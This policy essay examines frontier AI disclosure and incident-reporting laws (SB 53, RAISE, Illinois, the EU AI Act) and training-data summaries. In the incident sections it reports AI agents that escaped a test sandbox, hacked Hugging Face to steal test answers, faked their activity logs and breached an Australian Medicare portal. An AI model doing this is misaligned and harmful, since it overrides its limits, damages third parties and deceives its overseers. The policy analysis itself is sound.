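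Vetted experts, such as independent evaluators who sign confidentiality agreements, often understand the technology better than officials do, but they can't order a company to change anything. Their access tends to come with conditions. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, an employee of METR, which evaluates frontier models, describes preparing a report on risks at several AI companies. METR had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant, which left little chance to discover unexpected problems. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. When a wider group of peers joined the discussion, they raised many new considerations.

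A sensible default is to give each kind of information to the narrowest audience that can act on it. The table applies this rule to some common cases.

| Information | Narrowest useful audience | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of how a model should behave | The public | Users and voters need to know the rules that the model follows |
| Safety framework, with a summary of the evidence that the company follows it | The public | Customers, researchers and legislators can compare companies and challenge weak claims |
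| Who can use capabilities that the company hasn't released | The public, in general terms | People need to know if a small group is gaining unusual power |
| Detailed results on biological or cyber capabilities | A secure government agency | It can warn defenders, and the details could help attackers |
| An unpatched software flaw | Whoever maintains the software | They can fix it before others learn of it |
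| Incident reports | A government agency, with anonymised versions for other developers | The agency can investigate, and other developers can check for the same fault |
| How models work inside the company, and with how much autonomy | Vetted experts | Judging the risk takes technical skill, and the details are commercially sensitive |
| Results of attacks on the company's own safeguards | Vetted experts and a government agency | Experts can find remaining weaknesses, and the agency can press for repairs |
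| Weights and training methods | Nobody outside by default, with supervised inspection where needed | A copy is valuable to thieves, and inspectors can answer most questions on site |

CSET and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* support much of this sorting. On risk management, CSET wants companies to publish enough evaluation and red-teaming results for external experts to reach their own conclusions.

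The rule has two weaknesses. People can't always tell in advance who will be able to act, as METR found when the wider discussion began, and an audience that is able to act may still fail to. Publishing a confidential report's existence, date and general subject would let outsiders ask what the agency did about it. Setting a date for the report itself to become public, unless the agency gives a reason to keep it secret longer, would help with both problems.

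### Four regimes for AI research

The most radical recent proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, rejects the narrowest-audience rule almost completely. It is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit known for its 2025 forecast of dangerous AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered the new plan in July.

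The plan compares four transparency regimes. Under all four, each of the two governments must be able to verify how the other uses its AI chips without relying on trust. Model weights must be secure against theft by a state, and the public must still be able to use frontier models.

| Regime | Who sees the research | What leaves the research data centres | Algorithmic progress that would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
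| Total research transparency | Everyone | Nearly all algorithms, code and documentation, but not weights or much of the training data | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers, with US and Chinese auditors | Redacted reports, weights on their way to approved data centres, and the researchers themselves | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who must stay on site | Weights on their way to approved data centres | About 14% |
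| Halt | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | Nothing new | No estimate |

The group prefers total research transparency. Companies would still own the data centres, but members of the public could buy computing time inside them and run experiments on unfinished models. To protect the weights, the data centres would release only about one megabyte of data per second. That limit wouldn't be enough alone, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, could pass through in about 12 days. The system would therefore also copy all outgoing data to a public database, where other people might notice an attempt to steal the weights.

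The leak percentages are rough guesses, and the group says that its members aren't security experts. If the percentages are about right, filtered transparency is a poor choice for anyone mainly worried about leaks. It gives up most public scrutiny, yet nearly half of the progress still leaks, largely because researchers take what they know home with them. Cutting the leakage to 14% requires keeping researchers on site. The percentages also don't show how quickly ideas would leak, which matters because a rival gains much less from learning of a method two years late than from reading about it the same day.

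### Is poor regulation worse than covert projects?

More openness helps secret projects that break the agreement, but it should also lead to better regulation. The choice between the regimes therefore depends largely on whether secret projects or poor regulation is the greater danger. The AI Futures Project thinks poor regulation is.

It mainly argues that if research stays secret, the only experts who know the latest findings will work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate. Those officials would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and whether a company's safety case, its structured argument that a system is safe enough, is convincing. Publication would let anyone check the reasoning. It would also weaken the incentive to race, because a company would gain little from a risky new method that competitors could copy at once. METR's experience of working with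 redactions supports the argument about expertise.

There are also reasons to think covert projects would struggle. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the US getting clear evidence. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts the chance that a covert project reaches very advanced AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%. If that is right, keeping algorithms secret could reduce this danger by at most 10 percentage points. However, the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

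The same source puts the chance that the agreement dissolves or seriously degrades at about 50%, and the argument for total transparency is weakest if that happens. Under the plan, companies must publish new algorithms even if regulators then ban their use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that these banned methods would pile up, and that anyone who broke the agreement could gain a large advantage almost instantly by using them. More companies and countries would also be able to do so. The AI Futures Project sees some benefit in having many capable companies, because one company or government would find it harder to dominate. The two sides therefore disagree about whether many contenders or a few would be safer if the agreement fails.

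The *AI 2040* scenario illustrates the trade-off. Researchers come close to a method that would let models keep learning after release. Companies and nonprofits notice at once and debate the dangers in public, but the discovery would also be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

Some critics would restrict research instead. One commenter in the AI Futures Project's online discussion proposes security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons research. Another replies that the US and Chinese governments would then both know about any dangerously efficient algorithm and could each run it in secret. The project adds that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to assess safety cases. The project's own proposal could also distort research, because companies that couldn't hide their results might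 avoid studies that could embarrass them.

The claim that poor regulation is the greater danger is plausible if governments have already located nearly all the chips and the agreement looks likely to last, but much weaker otherwise. No such agreement exists, so a company that published its best algorithms today would be giving them to competitors who have all their chips and face no limit on using them.

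Publishing evidence about risk doesn't depend on those conditions. Test results, incident summaries and safety frameworks reveal little about how to build a better model, so the estimated leaks of algorithms give companies little reason to withhold this evidence. The METR employee who praised total research transparency expects a more limited version in practice, built on third-party auditing, because full transparency would require companies to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States to give up much of its lead over China.

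## Writing reporting duties into law

A reporting law has to specify who should know what, using definitions and dates that a company's lawyers can follow. Four recent laws try to do this for frontier AI: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE), Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act and the EU's AI Act, which has a code of practice to fill in the details. The three state laws share most of their wording, so their differences show the effects of particular drafting choices.

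As of early December 2026, only the Californian and European rules apply. RAISE and the Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law's duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Where the laws came from

The US government briefly had a reporting rule of its own. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), how they protected its weights and how it performed in red-teaming. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but most state bills still use its threshold as their reference point, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

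California's legislature had meanwhile passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned the expert group that wrote the California Report. Bommasani and colleagues based the report's principles on "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but it makes them disclose what they do and gives other people ways to check it. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, mentions publishing internal red-teaming results and perhaps setting up a public registry of AI incidents, like those for aviation and pharmaceuticals.

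State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then expanded a smaller bill, SB 53. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) presents the new provisions as building on the report. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act that December and the final version, closer to California's law, in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July.

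The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable models four broadly worded duties: to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice sets out how the companies that sign it will meet those duties.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the European AI Office |
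| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
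| Outside checks | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |

### Which companies to cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets two tiers of duties. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, must publish a basic report when it releases the model and must report serious incidents. Only a "large" developer, whose revenue with its affiliates passed $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and its risk assessments. Revenue is easy to check, and the threshold spares start-ups a good deal of paperwork. However, most of the law would not apply to a well-funded laboratory that has a powerful model but nothing to sell.

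Compute is harder to check. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those figures, the state laws would cover two developers, xAI and OpenAI, while the EU's strictest tier would cover all eighteen or so models. The real number above 10²⁶ is probably larger, since developers have stopped publishing the compute of their biggest models. This weakens the threshold, because a regulator without its own evidence has to wait for a company to say that it is covered.

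There are a few ways to reduce this problem. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from January 2027 and to look for ones that people outside the company can verify, although only the legislature can change the definitions. The EU's AI Office can designate a model below the threshold, which helps with small but very capable models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. New York also requires disclosure statements. A register of these filings costs little and makes it easier to see which companies have not filed.

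### What to publish, what to file and how often

The safety framework is the main public document under all three state laws. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does in that case and how it protects unreleased model weights. In California, the framework must describe how the company "approaches" each topic. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the amended RAISE Act, requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them.

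That difference may matter more than it seems to, because a company breaks either law if it doesn't follow its own framework, which makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. California's wording lets a cautious lawyer choose the vague promise, while New York's gives a regulator grounds to object to it. If frameworks get shorter or vaguer after a law takes effect, its drafters probably got this incentive wrong.

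When a company releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The system card that companies already publish counts as the report if it contains the required information. Illinois calls for the summaries to be machine-readable, which would save a lot of searching for people who compare companies, such as the transparency index researchers.

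Companies can redact any of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. But SB 53 doesn't give any agency a routine right to read the original, so the main deterrent to redacting too much is the risk of a lawsuit.

Incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal deployment go to the state in confidence, and both are exempt from public records laws. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made the internal assessments public, according to an analysis by California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The public gets a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on incidents, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. This is much less than the registry described in the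 California Report would provide. Other developers don't get the individual reports either. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives the fuller documents, and companies may publish redacted or summarised versions.

The state laws require some updates on a schedule and others after specific events. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore loosen a commitment in the week of a major release and explain why a month later. Requiring publication before the change takes effect would prevent this, but it would also delay changes that make the framework stricter. A transparency report is required only when a model is deployed, which the laws define as making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. Companies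 therefore don't have to publish one for a model they use only internally.

### What counts as an incident

The definition of an incident decides whether any of the deadlines matter. All three states require reports of the same four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
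- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

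Only the fourth category covers near misses. Under the first, a developer whose model weights were stolen would have nothing to report until somebody was hurt, however dangerous the model. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, late changes to SB 53 narrowed some categories to incidents that result in actual harm. But the act's whistleblower protections kept a wider definition, which also counts the theft of weights if it leads to property damage.

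Within months, an incident at OpenAI tested the definition. In June and July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) exploited a software flaw during an internal cybersecurity test to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. In August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

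A company or a state official can always argue that faking logs didn't materially raise the risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, even though it sounds a lot like the deception in the fourth category. That threshold is suitable for defining a catastrophe but too high for triggering reports, because nearly all the events that could give early warning of a catastrophe are smaller than one.

The public learned about the hack because OpenAI disclosed it. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed their own incidents, and Fortune counted 19 published cases of OpenAI agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June. This voluntary publication is better than the legal minimum and gives researchers real cases to study. But OpenAI chose the timing, and nobody outside the company can tell what fraction of its known cases the 19 represent. Reuters, for example, linked OpenAI to an undisclosed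 May incident involving a German website.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a request that would extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. These would include conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, so near misses would count. The harm threshold was a bigger obstacle than the stages the law covered, since the state's incident form already includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

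The EU's definition is much wider. It covers death or serious harm to a single person, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A definition this wide could easily produce more reports than a small office can handle. A drafter might ask for a few lines about every security breach and a full account only of the grave ones.

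### Deadlines, penalties and readers

California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company can spend weeks deciding whether it has discovered one. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Illinois uses the same test of reasonable belief, which makes it harder for a company to delay a report by putting off its conclusion. The Illinois Senate Democrats' statement on the signed law, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, confirms that the Illinois deadline is also 72 hours, not the 15 days given by CSIS.

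The EU code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Very short deadlines lead to mistakes in reports, but this is tolerable if companies can correct them later, as the state laws all allow.

California cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with revenue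 of $10 billion. The American penalties are too small to deter a frontier company by themselves, but they may still have some effect because a lawsuit brings publicity and forces a company to produce documents. Only the attorney general can bring such a lawsuit in California and Illinois. In New York, the new office shares enforcement with the attorney general, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*.

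Which office receives a report affects what happens to it. California sends reports to an office that is used to coordinating disaster responses. New York's office is part of a financial regulator and can write rules. It charges large developers for its running costs, so its budget needn't depend on the legislature's interest in AI. Illinois sends every incident report to both its emergency agency and the official who can sue, which makes it harder for one office to ignore a report but may make companies more guarded in what they write.

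### The Medicare breach

A breach in Australia shows how these choices work together. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

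OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. The agency's staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

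Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been compromised.

The table shows how each law would have applied to the breach if all four had been in force and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August.

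| Law | Would it require a report? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE | Almost certainly not | 15 August | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois law | Almost certainly not | 15 August | Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general |
| EU AI Act and code | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | European AI Office |

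This case doesn't meet the state laws' definition of a reportable incident because nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent hacked a third party rather than deceiving OpenAI. It is less clear whether the EU's rules apply. A breach of a government health portal could well count as serious, but the rules are for models on the European market, and this was an internal agent whose victim was far from Europe.

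Even a report filed on time would have gone to the wrong country. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and Illinois has a similar list. New York's office may, but doesn't have to, send them to "other governmental entities", which could perhaps include a foreign government. All three laws require an urgent warning to the appropriate authority, but only when a critical safety incident threatens imminent death or serious physical injury.

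So Australia would probably not have learned any sooner, except perhaps through Brussels. A duty to notify the victim would have helped more. With a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to write to Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days before it did. But 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email had passed by the time of OpenAI's internal record, and a deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened those 54 days. The evidence was in OpenAI's own logs, but nobody had looked. Only a duty to monitor, like the one OpenAI proposed to California, could have shortened that part of the delay.

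Australia was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. A government that wants early warnings needs a contact point that companies know about and that someone monitors day and night. The Australian government has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027, which could require companies to report and the government to maintain such a contact point.

### Evidence without inspectors

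In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August 2026 hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

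The best reply is that SB 53 is meant to make companies produce evidence about risks now so that legislators can write better rules later. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of how to implement the law. In it, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law in these terms, as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, and call it a critical first step that shouldn't be the last. The act itself supports this view, since it provides for yearly reviews of its definitions and includes a finding that smaller developers may need further legislation.

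This is a fair defence of passing a light law early, but it means the law should be judged by the evidence it produces, which is useful only if it is reliable and includes the events that matter. SB 53 did badly at capturing those events in its first year. The Hugging Face hack did generate evidence for later law, including a legislative hearing and a proposed amendment from the company responsible, but all of it came from voluntary disclosure. The episode also exposed the flaw in the definition quickly and with little harm, which will count for more in the law's favour if California fixes the flaw.

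Singer and colleagues say that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, strengthen the wider system for evaluating models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They say implementation should start with three decisions: which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should triage incident reports. They argue that these early choices will shape the state's practice for years, and New York and Illinois have already copied California's framework. One of the study's authors now works at the office that receives California's reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

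California's first yearly incident report, due from January 2027, will be an early test of how well the law defines a reportable incident. An empty report after a summer of publicly known breaches would suggest that the definition is still too narrow, while one full of trivial events would suggest that it is too broad or that companies are reporting more than they need to in order to protect themselves.

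### Powers to ask questions

A reporting duty produces answers only to questions the drafter thought of in advance. After the Hugging Face hack, members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success, according to Mission Local. OpenAI did let in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, but they looked at only 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem. Their remit did not cover what OpenAI knew and when, which is what a legislator would most like to find out.

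The usual remedy is a standing power to request information. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough. The Commission can use either power even if no incident has crossed a threshold. SB 53 has no equivalent. California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the hack, but an investigation requires a prior suspicion.

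From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. Under the Senate-passed text, a developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The developer then publishes a redacted report and sends it to the state. The auditor checks compliance with the developer's own framework, so the audit is only as demanding as the framework. But it lets an outsider ask to see the evidence every year, which neither California nor New York does.

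Broad powers to obtain documents may lead companies to write fewer candid ones, because they would expect any internal document to reach a regulator. A sensible power would cover existing records and require the agency to give a reason for each request, but not to prove wrongdoing first. An agency that had to prove wrongdoing first would be in the same position as the defendants who had to justify access to DNA software they had never seen.

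### Federal law and preemption

Congress could preempt all of the state rules by passing a federal law that overrides them. It hadn't done so by autumn 2026, and Mission Local notes that the United States still has no comprehensive AI law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state laws.

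An executive order alone can't cancel a state law, so SB 53 stands unless Congress preempts it or a court strikes it down. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that legal challenges are possible. The law firm Wilson Sonsini considers the Illinois law broader and more burdensome than what the administration seems to want from states. For now, a developer operating nationwide must meet the strictest of the three laws, which Davis Wright Tremaine calls a de facto national standard.

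CSIS thinks the state laws could serve as a blueprint for a federal one. If a federal law preempts the state ones, its effect on the information gap will depend on whether it imposes reporting duties of its own or very few. Federal officials have wanted more information since Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find software flaws, but the June 2026 order on access to models before release made participation voluntary.

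California and New York can each designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as their own. A company that follows the designated rule also meets the state's reporting duty, and one that breaks it also breaks the state law. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits. The duty to report security incidents that a federal task force announced in October could become the first candidate if its definition of an incident is broad enough.

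## Documenting training data

SB 53 and similar laws deal with risks and incidents and largely leave out training data. Separate rules in the EU and California require companies to publish a summary of the data they train on. The largest AI companies have published dozens of summaries under the EU rule, but most are too vague to be very useful.

### Who needs to know about the data

An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her books needs to know whether it did before she can decide whether to sue or ask for a licence. Suing first and then looking for evidence is expensive, as the *New York Times* found in its case against OpenAI. Similarly, people in the EU can ask a company to delete their personal data, but few will if they don't know the company has it.

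Researchers need to know what was in the training data to interpret test results. If a benchmark's questions and answers were in the training data, the model may be recalling them, and its score will overstate how well it handles new problems. A developer can check by searching the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020 and found that a bug had left some test material in the data. Retraining would have cost too much, so it kept the model and analysed how much the overlap had affected the scores. This kind of search misses reworded or translated questions, so even a careful developer can underestimate the overlap.

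Outsiders can only check indirectly whether a model was trained on a test's questions. They can write new questions of similar difficulty and see whether the model's score drops. Some test makers also put a unique string of characters in their files, and a model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on the file. Failure to reproduce it proves little, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it word for word.

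Safety researchers also want to know whether a developer removed dangerous material, since filtering can keep a model from learning about biological threats. To judge a filter, they need to know which topics it targeted, how much it removed and how much it missed.

### From datasheets to law

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. Their paper, *Datasheets for Datasets*, lists questions for a dataset's creators to answer: why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what uses it is suited to, and who maintains it. Model cards, which describe trained models in a similar way, followed in 2019.

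Model cards and datasheets are voluntary, and many developers skip them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey in which only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face had a model card. Datasheets also suit frontier models poorly, because they rely on somebody who knows the dataset well, and nobody has read the billions of pages in a web crawl. The EU and California therefore require a coarser summary of all the data used to develop a model or system.

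The EU's form is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) lists twelve topics. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through them. The table matches these topics to the EU's fields.

| Information | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
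| Size | One of three broad ranges for each type of data, such as text or images | Number of data points, as a range if necessary |
| Content | Types of content and languages | Types of data, and how the datasets serve the system's purpose |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest | Sources or owners |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and of what type | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
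| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Sources or owners |
| Web crawling | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Sources or owners |
| User data | Whether the company used any, and from which products | Whether the data includes personal or aggregate consumer information |
| Synthetic data | Whether the company used any, and which AI models produced it | Whether the developer used any |
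| Copyright | How the company respects opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected material |
| Cleaning | General measures against illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why |
| Dates | Latest collection date | Collection period, date of first use, and whether collection continues |

The EU rule covers every general-purpose model on the EU market, including open-source ones. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to document older ones. A company must publish a summary by the time its model goes on the market. If it later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, and the maximum fines are the same as for the AI Act's other rules on these models.

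AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since January 2022, including free ones. A developer must post its summary before it releases a system or a substantial update in California. The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems that operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law.

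The European Commission built trade-secret protection into each field instead of creating a separate exemption, and required the least detail where it thought secrecy mattered most. A company must name large public datasets, because anyone can download them, but it doesn't have to name the firms that license data to it or disclose the proportions in which it mixed its sources. AB 2013 has no trade-secret provision and doesn't define the "high-level" information it requires, as Conventus Law points out, so each developer has to guess how much detail is enough.

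Neither law requires developers to disclose whether test questions were in the training data. The EU template also covers only the removal of illegal content, and a lot of material that could help someone build a biological weapon is legal. California's question about data cleaning comes closer to covering the removal of such material, but a developer can answer it in one sentence.

### One summary, three readers

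OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market, so it was on time.

A newspaper publisher can learn from OpenAI's completed template that the company used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and its own crawler, GPTBot. OpenAI designed GPTBot to obey robots.txt, a file that specifies what crawlers may take from a site, so the publisher can block it from now on. But the publisher can't find out whether its articles are already in the data. Common Crawl comes in dated snapshots, and OpenAI doesn't identify the ones it used. Where the template requires domain names, OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". The template also has yes and no boxes for whether the company has licensed data from rights holders, but OpenAI added a third box,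 "Other", and ticked it instead.

The field for domain names gives "example.com" as an example and suggests attaching a downloadable file, which is hard to reconcile with a list of categories. OpenAI may still have an argument, because the Commission's notice describes the list as in "summarised narrative form" and MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about its scope.

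The dates are puzzling too. OpenAI says its crawling period ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in December 2015. According to Popular AI, the company's California disclosure dates the start of data collection to around 2018. OpenAI doesn't explain these dates, though there may be an innocent explanation, such as the use of older pages that another organisation had gathered. GPTBot dates from 2023, so a publisher that blocked it then can't tell whether OpenAI kept earlier copies of its pages.

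For a safety researcher, the most useful facts are that some of the data was collected as late as 6 August 2026 and that professionals created examples of real office work for training. A test made of similar tasks may therefore overstate the model's ability. OpenAI repeatedly mentions filtering for safety but doesn't explain what it filtered out. The sizes are no help either, because OpenAI ticked the top range for text, images, audio and video, which for text means 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) or more.

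A regulator can get more out of the document because it can ask the company about gaps and oddities. OpenAI states that it used public datasets of all four types, but the only large one it names is Common Crawl, for text. Under the template, a dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. If no image dataset was that big, OpenAI must have used at least 34 image datasets, since 33 datasets of 3% each add up to only 99%. The same is true of audio and video. That is possible, but an incomplete list seems at least as likely, and the AI Office could find out which with one letter to OpenAI. No one can tell from the summary alone whether any of OpenAI's answers are true.

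### How well companies comply

In January 2026, Blankvoort and Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and Gahntz of Mozilla searched for summaries and found only five, one of which Microsoft hadn't labelled as a summary. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI and Google instead described the data very briefly in the model cards for their new models in 2025.

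The researchers graded each summary on 242 points, weighted by importance. The points cover transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it). Apertus, a Swiss public model, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%.

The approach of enforcement greatly increased the number of summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 by 7 August. The lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80, and also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the lab couldn't find one. The table shows the tracker's results for some of the companies.

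| Company | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
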